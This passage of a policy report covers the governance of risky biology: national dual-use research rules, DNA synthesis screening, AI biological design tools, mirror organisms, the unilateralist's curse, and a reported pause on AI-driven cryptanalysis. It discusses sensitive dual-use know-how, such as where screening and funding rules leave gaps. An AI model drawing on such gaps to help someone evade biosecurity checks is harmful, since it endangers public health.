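| Denmark | Statutes for safety and security | As in the EU; list of agents for security | All |
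| Britain | Statutes for safety and security; funders' guidance for misuse | Assessment of risk; list of agents for security | All for safety and security; grant applicants for misuse |
| Canada | Statute | Risk group of the agent; a plan for dual-use risks | All that handle agents above the lowest risk group |

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, divides biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations established in China may do high-risk or medium-risk work, and they must first get approval or file a record with the authorities. The law bans research that endangers public health. Fines can reach 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), or more if the offender made a lot of money from the work, and regulators can bar the people responsible from the field for life.

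Separate Chinese regulations, dating from 2004, put pathogens into four classes. A laboratory needs official approval for experiments with the two most dangerous classes, and private individuals may not run a pathogen laboratory. Since December 2023, ethics rules have also required a second review by outside experts for some sensitive projects, including the synthesis of new species that could greatly affect human health. The rules are strict as written, but outsiders see few of the decisions that officials make under them, so it is hard to tell how often they refuse approval.

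The EU has no law specifically on dual-use research. One directive protects workers from biological agents, and another governs genetically modified micro-organisms in laboratories. Under the second, a laboratory assigns each project to one of four risk classes and needs a national authority's consent before starting work in the top two. Export controls occasionally apply to research results too. In 2012, the Dutch government made scientists in Rotterdam obtain an export licence before publishing a bird flu study.

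Member states have supplemented this base in different ways. Germany's Ethics Council, an official advisory body, recommended a law on dual-use research in 2014, but the government did not adopt one. German science academies and funders instead encouraged institutions to set up their own ethics committees for "security-relevant" research, and more than a hundred did. The committees' opinions are generally advisory. Denmark, by contrast, passed a biosecurity law in 2008, under which anyone, including companies and hospitals, needs a licence from a national biosecurity centre to hold listed agents or related equipment.

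Britain's system resembles Germany's but has firmer security rules. Higher-risk genetic modification work needs consent from the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace regulator, which can inspect or prosecute. Under a 2001 anti-terrorism law, laboratories must tell the Home Office if they hold listed pathogens and must follow police directions on security. To prevent misuse of results, Britain relies largely on its main research funders, which ask applicants to consider the risk.

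Canada has the most complete system of the group. Under its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, fully in force since 2015, anyone who works with agents above the lowest risk group needs a licence from the national public health agency, which also conducts inspections. Applicants who intend to do research must submit a plan for managing its risks, including dual-use risks. These rules also apply to privately funded work. However, licence holders still make much of the judgement about particular experiments themselves, and Canada has no equivalent of the American list of outcomes that rule out funding.

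### One study in four laboratories

In a hypothetical case set in the spring of 2027, the American guidance has been published and four laboratories want to begin the same study. The study might make a pathogen more dangerous, involves genetic modification and needs a BSL-3 laboratory. The pathogen is not on the American select-agent list.

At a federally funded American university, the scientist seeking an NIH grant would probably declare the study "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. The university's committee would assess it, and if NIH was interested, the government's review body would spend up to three more months reviewing it. If the reviewers saw a substantial risk of one of the listed outcomes, NIH could not fund the study. Otherwise it could proceed in a modified form, and the university would check at least once a year that the scientist was keeping to the plan.

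Universities may be stricter than the government requires. The University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* page, written for its own scientists, lists the seven outcomes but leaves out the condition that the work could seriously harm society. A scientist who relied on that page alone would send more studies for review and think some fundable ones were banned.

An American company without federal money could start the study once its managers agreed. It would not need approval from a federal official or have to submit the risk assessment required of the university. Workplace law would still require it to protect its staff from recognised hazards, and a few cities, such as Cambridge in Massachusetts, require a local permit for genetic modification regardless of who funds the work.

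A German institute would classify the project, probably in the second-highest class, and apply to the authority of its federal state. The authority would have up to 90 days to decide, or 45 if it had already approved the laboratory for work of that class. Its officials would check the containment, waste treatment and staff training. If these were in order, they would have little ground to refuse over possible misuse of the results. The institute's ethics committee could object but usually could not stop the work.

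A Chinese state laboratory would need accreditation for BSL-3 work and, if the pathogen was in one of the top two classes, approval for the experiment from provincial or national health officials. The Biosecurity Law would probably require a further approval or filing, and an ethics committee would also review the project. Germany would require fewer permissions. However, the Chinese state would own the laboratory, pay for the study and decide whether to allow it, so the outcome would depend on how willing one part of the government was to refuse another.

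In this example, the rules differ most between two American laboratories, one at a university and one at a company. A scientist whose grant application fails at the university could legally take the idea to the company without leaving the country. Few companies would want it, however, because such a study carries a great deal of liability and has no obvious product. The incentive to move is therefore weaker than the rules alone suggest, at least for now.

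### Whether the ban weakens preparation for outbreaks

Many scientists think the American policy will do harm even where it works as intended. Experiments that change a pathogen's traits can help show how it might evolve, which vaccines would still work and what to look for in patients. ASM (2026), which represents microbiologists, said the "resulting ban on swaths of research" would leave the country less prepared. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead.

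A second worry is that the policy will discourage research it allows. Huxiu reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that scientists often cannot predict an experiment's result, which is why they do the experiment. With five years of funding at stake, a cautious scientist may drop a harmless project that seems close to what the policy restricts. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has campaigned for tighter controls, shares some of this concern. In a *Science* story excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, he said the ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

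The government replies that the ban is narrow. The federal health department, HHS, says the policy preserves work on vaccines, treatments and diagnostics, under safeguards. The government also says it does not intend to impede basic or applied research, and describes the policy as "a single, clear standard" that replaces several subjective ones. In a footnote, it tells reviewers to weigh a study's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm. Officials also say existing safeguards were inadequate because agencies had been reviewing the risks of research they themselves wanted to fund.

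The reply is convincing on independent review but less so on clarity. A standard that depends on an undefined "substantial risk" and on harm to "society" is about as subjective as a list of 15 agents, though it is less likely to become outdated. The reassurance about medical research would be more convincing if the suspensions of 2025 had been better targeted. They halted work on tuberculosis, which experts do not usually regard as a likely source of a sudden epidemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics. Some of the other halted projects studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly. ASM (2025) and 39 other organisations protested to NIH that the suspensions included research "long recognized as essential to public health".

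NIH made those decisions under the executive order, before the new definitions and the review body existed, so they are an imperfect guide to later ones. The critics have not shown how many vaccines or treatments depended on experiments that the policy would now forbid. The forty suspended projects will be an early test of both sides' claims. If the review body clears the tuberculosis and antibody work within its 90 days, the fear of a broad ban will look exaggerated. If those projects are still waiting in the summer of 2027, scientists planning new ones will probably choose other topics.

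## DNA synthesis, AI biology tools and mirror organisms

Most biosafety rules apply to people who hold or alter a pathogen, so they often don't cover companies that make DNA to order, developers of AI software for biology or chemists who build mirror-image molecules. The United States is starting to require federally funded scientists to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, and the EU may soon require everyone who sells DNA there to screen orders. Biological AI tools have almost no rules of their own. Mirror organisms, which would be built from mirror-image molecules, are still hypothetical, and so far they are governed by little more than scientists' appeals to one another not to create them.

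### How DNA companies check orders

A biologist can order a DNA sequence online from a company and receive the molecule by post. *Emerging biotech atlas part two*, a guide by the European think tank CFG, describes DNA synthesis as writing genetic sequences rather than reading them. Laboratories use it to develop vaccines, enzymes and crops, and some now own benchtop machines that make DNA on site. A customer might also be able to order genetic material from a dangerous agent without access to a laboratory that holds it. Rules about who may hold a pathogen would then apply too late to prevent the order.

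To prevent this, a company compares each order with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also checks who the customer is and whether they have a plausible reason to want the material. A vaccine laboratory may need a sequence that matches the database, so a specialist looks at doubtful cases and asks the customer to explain. The company can then fill the order, refuse it or tell the authorities.

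Companies started screening DNA orders by choice. Private groups developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s, and the US government issued its first guidance, a voluntary "best practice", in 2010, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common protocol. An international technical standard has also existed since 2024, but no government has to adopt it.

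Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. The true share is probably higher than one in ten, since some companies may screen without publicising it. The count also gives small suppliers the same weight as large ones. Still, the figure is far below the goal of having more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030, which Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*.

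*Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union*, by the American research institute RAND, points out that companies bear the costs of screening while society as a whole gets the security. A supplier that skips the checks can sell more cheaply and deliver faster, so it may win customers from suppliers that screen.

### From good practice to a condition of funding

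The executive order of May 2025 that led to the American ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research also gave the White House 90 days to replace a 2024 framework on DNA screening. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by NTI, a Washington group that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The policy takes effect in stages, and fully in October 2027.

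A certified supplier must screen all but very short orders with software verified by NIST, the federal standards agency. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must normally run only jobs that verified software has authorised. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

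The main improvement over the 2024 framework is that suppliers no longer vouch for their own screening. NIST will set the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test both the software and the suppliers. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on an article in *Science*. But he warned that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

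Privately funded work is the larger gap, as it is for gain-of-function research, because the policy does not cover companies, individuals or laboratories without federal funds. Many suppliers will probably screen all customers because running two systems is inconvenient, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to start screening. The policy also does not cover older benchtop machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy them back or replace them but does not require them to do so.

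Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would make screening mandatory. Both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and NTI wants the sponsors to merge them and get the result passed early in the next Congress. Major American DNA companies have endorsed a law for the whole market, which would also bind their cheaper competitors. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) presents an appeal for mandatory screening and record-keeping from scientists, technologists and former White House officials. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed it, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. Signing was easy for them because the duties would fall on another industry, but screening would also limit the harm that somebody could do with advice from their models.

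Outside the United States, most screening rules are either voluntary or still before a legislature. The table draws on NTI for American policy and on *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) for the other governments.

| Government | Status at the end of 2026 | Who must comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Executive policy, in full force from October 2027 | Federally funded buyers and the suppliers they use | Loss of funding; liability for fraud |
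| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act; adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5 percent of global annual revenue |
| New Zealand | Stalled bill | Suppliers | Offences set out in the bill |
| Britain | Guidance from 2024 | Nobody; compliance is voluntary | None |
| China | No national rule or guidance | Nobody; some large suppliers follow the consortium's protocol | None |

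The EU proposal is the broadest, because it covers suppliers regardless of who pays for the research. The European Commission says it would address national rules that differ or do not exist. But national governments would carry out the audits, so regulators might still be stricter in some member states than in others.

China's lack of a rule is less serious than it looks in the table. Two of its major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, belong to the international consortium and attest that they screen. They also have a commercial reason to keep screening, because American customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a rule for the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, since foreign suppliers would have to follow it to sell there. The November policy will influence foreign suppliers less because it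 covers only purchases by federally funded buyers.

Screening is also imperfect, and AI may weaken it further. Joshua and colleagues accept that they might one day have to give it a lower priority.

### AI tools that frontier rules miss

AI tools now help design DNA before anyone orders it. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, define biological tools as "narrow but highly capable" AI tools trained on biological data. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Others design new proteins or predict how a change in a virus's genes will affect its behaviour. These tools give trained biologists new results, whereas a chatbot might explain existing textbook material to a beginner.

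A program that only designs proteins is not a general-purpose model, so the American states' frontier AI laws and the EU's rules for models do not cover it. Such programs also usually fall below the compute thresholds in those rules. ESM3, a large protein model released in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the states'. Many developers are university groups or young companies with too little revenue for most of the state duties to apply.

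The United States briefly had a reporting threshold for such models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for companies to report any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the figure for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The threshold would have covered ESM3, but it was still a crude test, because what a tool can do with pathogens depends heavily on the data its developers chose. A small model built for a worrying purpose may deserve more attention than a large one built for a harmless purpose.

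RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to assess the danger more directly. Their Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools rates a tool on how much it could help someone cause harm, how mature it is, and how easily people can get it. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the results for 57 state-of-the-art tools, of which 13 are rated "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they should get case-by-case follow-up.

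So about half of the tools merited at least a closer look. That proportion does not hold for biological AI in general, because the assessors chose advanced tools. A Red rating describes what someone could do with a tool, whether or not anyone has done it. The index leaves out the names of the tools, which is probably wise because the names would show people which tools to seek out for misuse, but the omission makes the ratings hard for outsiders to check.

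RAND concedes that assessments of this kind are mostly static, and is building an observatory to rate new tools as they appear. Governments will see more detail than the public. Developers will get a calculator for rating their own tools, but RAND does not intend it as a safety certificate, and neither the observatory nor the calculator imposes any requirements on them.

Existing law does not seem to impose any enforceable duty when an AI tool designs a protein, before anyone makes the physical material. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) found none in the 18 American and British laws, policies and guidance documents they reviewed for *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* at a hackathon in April 2026. They worked quickly and without independent legal review, so their finding is weak evidence by itself, but the American gain-of-function policy that followed in July is consistent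 with it.

The July policy does not prohibit "purely computational" work, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign "entity of concern". If scientists apply for funding to make what they have designed, the ordinary rules apply. The White House science office will also convene a group from several agencies to monitor AI in biology.

There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there. A file cannot infect anyone, most computational biology is useful, and officials would struggle to police software that people can copy. The policy therefore relies on somebody catching a dangerous design at the next step, when a scientist applies for a grant or a company receives an order for DNA. A scientist who has private money and uses a supplier that doesn't screen orders would avoid both checks.

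General-purpose AI makes the division between the two kinds of model harder to maintain. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, discusses agents that can plan a long task and operate specialised biological tools as part of it. If a large company's agent runs a university's protein model, the American state laws cover the agent but not the model, although the risk may come from the combination. A careful company would include such tools in its own safety tests, but it cannot change or withdraw software that belongs to someone else.

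The remedies proposed so far are either voluntary or consist of more monitoring. NTI's *safeguarding against global catastrophe* recommends "managed access", in which developers sort their tools by risk and verify the people who want the more dangerous ones. This could work for tools that run on the developer's servers, but not for tools that people have already downloaded. In Europe, the Biotech Act would set up an advisory group whose tasks include monitoring AI models in biology, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*.

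### A warning before anyone could build mirror life

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural DNA and RNA are right-handed, and natural proteins are left-handed. Chemists can already make some of the reversed versions, which may be useful in medicines. A mirror organism would consist entirely of reversed molecules. None exists, but Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to develop one in 10 to 30 years.

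Immune systems, predators and most medicines work by recognising molecules of the usual handedness. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) explains that mirror bacteria could evade all of them and do irreversible harm to people, animals and plants. No one can test this without making a living mirror bacterium, so the argument is based on what biologists know about ordinary bacteria.

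In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had once hoped to build a mirror cell, published a warning in *Science* alongside a long technical report. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes the report's conclusion that mirror bacteria "should not be developed". The group asked funders not to support attempts to make them unless new evidence showed that the danger was much smaller than it seemed. It did not ask chemists to stop making mirror molecules. By contrast, governments wrote rules for gain-of-function research after scientists had done the controversial experiments.

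The warning has led to many meetings. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes how the international scientific community took up the subject. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held a workshop on the risks, benefits and governance of mirror biology and published the proceedings in 2026. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, has a policy working group that includes scientists from Tianjin, Manchester and Johannesburg. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Mirror Life Webinar* (2026) notes a "growing global consensus" about research towards self-replicating mirror organisms, which the agency expects to bring serious threats and no benefits.

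That consensus is soft law at most. The BWC would forbid a mirror organism made as a weapon, but it does not forbid peaceful research, and no treaty names mirror life. National rules cover mirror life imperfectly. The American definition of dangerous gain-of-function research refers to work that "enhances" an agent's properties, while a mirror bacterium would be an entirely new agent. Reviewers could probably stretch the definition to include it. China's ethics rules come closer to covering mirror life because they provide for outside review of some synthetic species.

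Nearly everyone agrees that mirror organisms should not be built, according to John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute cited in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). The dispute is about how early in the research a ban should apply. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want to ban or at least heavily restrict the research. Chemists who work on mirror molecules have the most to lose from a broad restriction, because a better way of making large mirror proteins could help them find drugs but would also bring a mirror cell closer. A ban on only the finished organism would not restrict their work, but it might not apply until a team had nearly built one.

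RAND advises the United States to approach China first and to be careful about what it says in public. An agreement among allies alone, or talk of a race, could persuade other governments that mirror life is worth having. This advice is sensible while no company or army has invested in mirror life. It will be harder to keep everyone from pursuing it once the supporting technology is cheap and some of it earns money.

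### Missing rules and missing enforcers

The main gap in the oversight of DNA synthesis is enforcement. Suppliers and governments broadly agree on what a responsible company should do, and many companies already do it. But NIST may not have the money to check compliance, and no one in Britain or China is responsible for checking it. The United States also lacks a rule for privately funded buyers, although two draft laws in Congress would create one.

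No rule covers biological AI tools, and one would be difficult to write because there is no clear way to decide which tools it should cover. Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a tool is, and a think tank's partly secret ratings are a weak basis for a law.

A rule against mirror organisms would be short, and no company would have to give up a product. Enforcing it would require detecting projects early, possibly years before they produced results. Companies that sell mirror-image molecular building blocks may be best placed to do this, which would make them responsible for customer checks like those DNA suppliers have spent twenty years learning to do.

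## What happens when each country and laboratory decides alone

Governments, companies and laboratories largely decide for themselves which risky projects to pursue. Even if all of them are careful and want what is best for everyone, a harmful project becomes more likely as more groups become able to start it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse.

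### Twenty careful laboratories

Suppose 20 laboratories consider the same experiment, which would do more harm than good. Each decides independently and has a 5 percent chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that all 20 decline is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 percent, so the chance that at least one proceeds is about 64 percent. With 50 laboratories, that chance rises to about 92 percent. With 20 laboratories that each err only 1 percent of the time, it is still about 18 percent. In general, if n laboratories each err independently with probability p, the chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

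In effect, the group with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, notes a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have imported rabbits, but one person's decision was enough.

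The calculation assumes that every group wants to serve the common good, that any of them can carry out the project alone, that the project's value does not depend on who does it, and that the groups' errors are independent. Real groups fit these assumptions only roughly, and nobody has measured the 5 percent error rate. Laboratories read the same papers and consult the same experts, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors coincided completely, the chance of anyone going ahead would fall to 5 percent, but in that case all 20 would do so. Self-interest increases the risk, because a group that expects money or fame from a project is more likely to talk itself into it.

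### A second opinion and a veto

Suppose each laboratory must also persuade an outside reviewer, who is equally fallible but judges independently. The laboratory and the reviewer would both approve a harmful experiment only 0.25 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of the 20 laboratories went ahead would drop from 64 percent to about 5 percent. This works only if a laboratory cannot look for another reviewer after a refusal.

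Bostrom and colleagues also suggest pooling information, following existing institutions, or holding a majority vote among the groups that could act. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines the next year. A group that cannot consult the others can still ask itself why nobody else has gone ahead. In one version of the model, four groups do best if each acts only when the benefit it expects is at least as large as the typical error in its estimate.

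National review solves the problem only within each country. If 20 countries each have a competent review board, the most optimistic board decides for the world, and the arithmetic is the same as for the 20 laboratories.

Requiring everyone to agree leads to the opposite error. If 20 groups must all consent to a valuable experiment, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 64 percent. Treaties that need every signatory's ratification have this weakness, as does the UN Security Council, where one permanent member can veto a resolution. A majority vote is much less sensitive to one group's mistake in either direction.

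The online forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who act alone do more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues consider a possible example, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. They reply that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones. They add that scholars once deferred so much to authority that some unilateral action was a useful corrective, whereas modern science rewards originality. A committee can reverse a mistaken refusal, although people may die because of the delay if the project was a vaccine, but nobody can recall a pathogen that is already spreading.

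### American money in Wuhan

The unilateralist's curse can arise even if scientists and companies stay where they are. If they also take rejected projects to wherever the rules are loosest, a single permissive country could undo the caution of all the others. The most disputed example in biology is American funding of coronavirus research in Wuhan around the time of the 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding.

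NIH gave EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, three awards worth about $8.0 million. EcoHealth passed $1.8 million of this to eight other organisations, including about $600,000 to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, according to *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor*, an audit by the federal health department's Office of Inspector General. The auditors concluded that neither NIH nor EcoHealth had monitored the work properly.

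People still disagree about what the experiments were. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, states as fact that NIH continued to fund gain-of-function research in Wuhan during the pause. NIH officials have maintained that the pause did not cover the experiments. A separate dispute is whether the pandemic began in a laboratory. Many scientists say that idea lacks evidence, according to *NIH oversight of EcoHealth grant rapped*.

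This is a weak example of regulatory arbitrage, however the two disputes are resolved. According to The Intercept (2023), the funding began in May 2014, five months before the pause, so the pause cannot have caused the collaboration. The pause also applied to federal money wherever scientists spent it, so an experiment in China had no legal advantage over one in North Carolina.

Foreign work did receive less scrutiny. The Washington Times (2023) reports that GAO found limited data on money that a grant recipient passes on, and none on money passed on a second time. *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Receive 81 of 109 Required*, an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General, reports that 81 of 109 required audit reports from foreign grant recipients were missing. NIH awarded such recipients about $257 million in fiscal year 2022. The new American limits on foreign research would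 stop some of this funding, but will not by themselves make the rest easier to trace.

### Horsepox

News broke in 2017 that David Evans, a Canadian virologist, had led the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox that no longer exists in nature and does not affect humans. Tonix, an American drug company, funded the work, hoping to develop a vaccine. Nautilus' *The Case for More Pox Research* explains that such a vaccine might work better than existing smallpox vaccines and have fewer side effects.

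Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar, argued in Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) that synthesizing horsepox crossed a "red line" because the research could help somebody recreate smallpox. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall were less alarmed in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*. They judged that even after publication, the technical difficulty of such work would limit misuse by some of the people who might attempt it.

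*Private-Sector Research Could Pose a Pandemic Risk* (Epstein, 2023) uses horsepox to illustrate the danger of research without government money. Private funding did put the project beyond the American rules that depend on federal grants. But Canada would have been an odd choice for a company seeking the loosest rules, because its pathogen law covers privately funded work. Tonix would probably have faced fewer checks in the United States, but the work took place in Canada, where the expert was. Canada's strict national system still allowed it, and there was no international body to give a second opinion.

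The horsepox synthesis fits the unilateralist's curse somewhat better than regulatory arbitrage. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asks whether it was a case of one scientist in 100 pursuing research that should be left alone. If 100 scientists each had a 1 percent chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one would make it would be 63 percent. However, nobody knows how many teams considered the project and declined, Tonix had a commercial motive, and experts still disagree about whether the project was a mistake.

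The first exception may also have made the next one easier. In January 2020, Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox, and hardly anyone objected (Koblentz, 2020, *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*).

### What moves when AI rules are strict

AI companies have kept some products out of the EU. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Apple delayed its main AI features there that year and released them the following spring. These disputes were mostly about privacy and competition law, and the AI Act's duties on models had not yet taken effect. Both companies changed where they offered products, but neither moved its research.

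Companies have moved computing abroad for reasons other than safety rules. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the original controls covered shipping a chip, not using one over the internet. Journalists have reported that Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner ByteDance, used such chips in Malaysian data centres. This is regulatory arbitrage, but the rule was meant to hold back a rival country's AI, not to make models safer.

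No developer is widely known to have moved a training run abroad to escape a safety rule. This is only mildly reassuring, because developers have had little reason to move. No leading government requires a license for training, and moving a training run would not free a developer from its obligations under EU law. A licensing requirement would be the first real test of whether developers would move.

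Downloadable weights let people get around national restrictions without relocating. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. Italians could still download the model and run it on their own computers. A country can block a service much more easily than a file, so for open-weight models the most permissive developer's decision largely applies everywhere.

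### Whether Europe's rules spread instead

Strict rules can also spread. A company that sells in Europe may find it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to make two versions of a product, and other governments may then copy those rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, and privacy law is the usual example.

European rules could affect frontier AI models sold elsewhere, because training is so expensive that developers would rather not build a separate model for Europe. A company also learns something about the model it sells in California from a safety test done for the European Commission. But a developer can delay a European launch or switch off a feature there, as Meta and Apple did, without changing anything for its other customers.

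Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, says the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI". It finds that many governments that might have copied the EU have turned away from strict regulation or towards deals with the United States and China. South Korea passed an AI law, but it uses the American states' compute threshold for safety duties, not the EU's.

Companies' behaviour gives the idea more support. Most major companies accepted the EU's code of practice, including American companies that could have refused, as Meta did. It is hard to say how much the code changed what they do, since several already published safety frameworks. Chatham House also describes the code as highly contested and open to political pressure. The EU's enforcement powers are still new, so the effect may come later.

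Governments can weaken a rule for fear of losing business, even before any company leaves. Chatham House reports that France and Germany, worried about competitiveness, successfully lobbied to soften the AI Act's requirements for the large models on which other products are built.

### A pause in code-breaking

In late 2026, several American AI companies reportedly stopped one line of research at their government's request. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found mathematical flaws in some of the encryption that keeps messages and payments secret on the internet, and both told the US government.

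*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration then asked the leading companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking agency. One of them said Anthropic's work had been paused since October. The NSA was also considering security clearances for sensitive research and a right to see important findings first.

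The request is not officially confirmed. On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against*, 2026), but it did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026).

The two companies did not mention a pause either in their joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026). They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. They had restricted access to their findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They also noted that American laboratories are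 not the only ones, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues for disclosing discoveries carefully, since defenders may need time to repair their systems, but against slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser reasons that cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument has some factual support. Two competitors separately found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third developer with similar models could probably do the same.

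How much a pause achieves depends on who else can do the work. If 20 groups could make the discovery and each had a 5 percent chance of going ahead, stopping three of them would reduce the chance that at least one did from 64 percent to only 58 percent. If only those three could make it, a pause by all three would remove the risk until others caught up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, thinks the second case is closer to the truth. He expects the pause to buy between a few months and a year or two, and predicts that Chinese open-weight models will make such discoveries after about 12 months. A Reuters source mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind.

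The pause could also push researchers abroad. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026), a cryptographer who strongly opposes the restrictions, predicts that some American colleagues will move to European universities. Anthropic has already barred its customers from using its models to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, and accepts that its safeguards may block some legitimate mathematics. The company expects the safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006 percent of sessions on its Opus models, though cryptographers presumably account for many of those sessions.

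Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. If Chinese developers are 90 days behind, a pause that began in October would let them catch up in January, before the two companies expect to finish. If they are a year behind, both companies should be ready in time, but many banks, hospitals and government offices may not be.

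## Why governments continue risky projects for national security

In the unilateralist's curse, a laboratory goes ahead because it underestimates the harm. A government can judge the harm correctly and still continue, because it thinks falling behind a rival would be worse. If the rival reasons the same way, both may take a risk that neither would have taken without a rival.

### The security dilemma

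In what political scientists call a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. This can happen even when neither side wants a war. If one country builds an AI system to find flaws in its own software, a neighbour has to consider that the system could also find flaws in the neighbour's software. So the neighbour builds one too, which seems to confirm the first country's fears.

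The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. The second condition holds for much of biology and AI. It is less clear whether AI favours attackers. R. David Edelman, a former White House cyber official, says in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026) that it may give defenders a major advantage, because it can repair badly written code that nobody has had the time or skill to fix. AI also lets attackers work much faster.

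### A race between two teams

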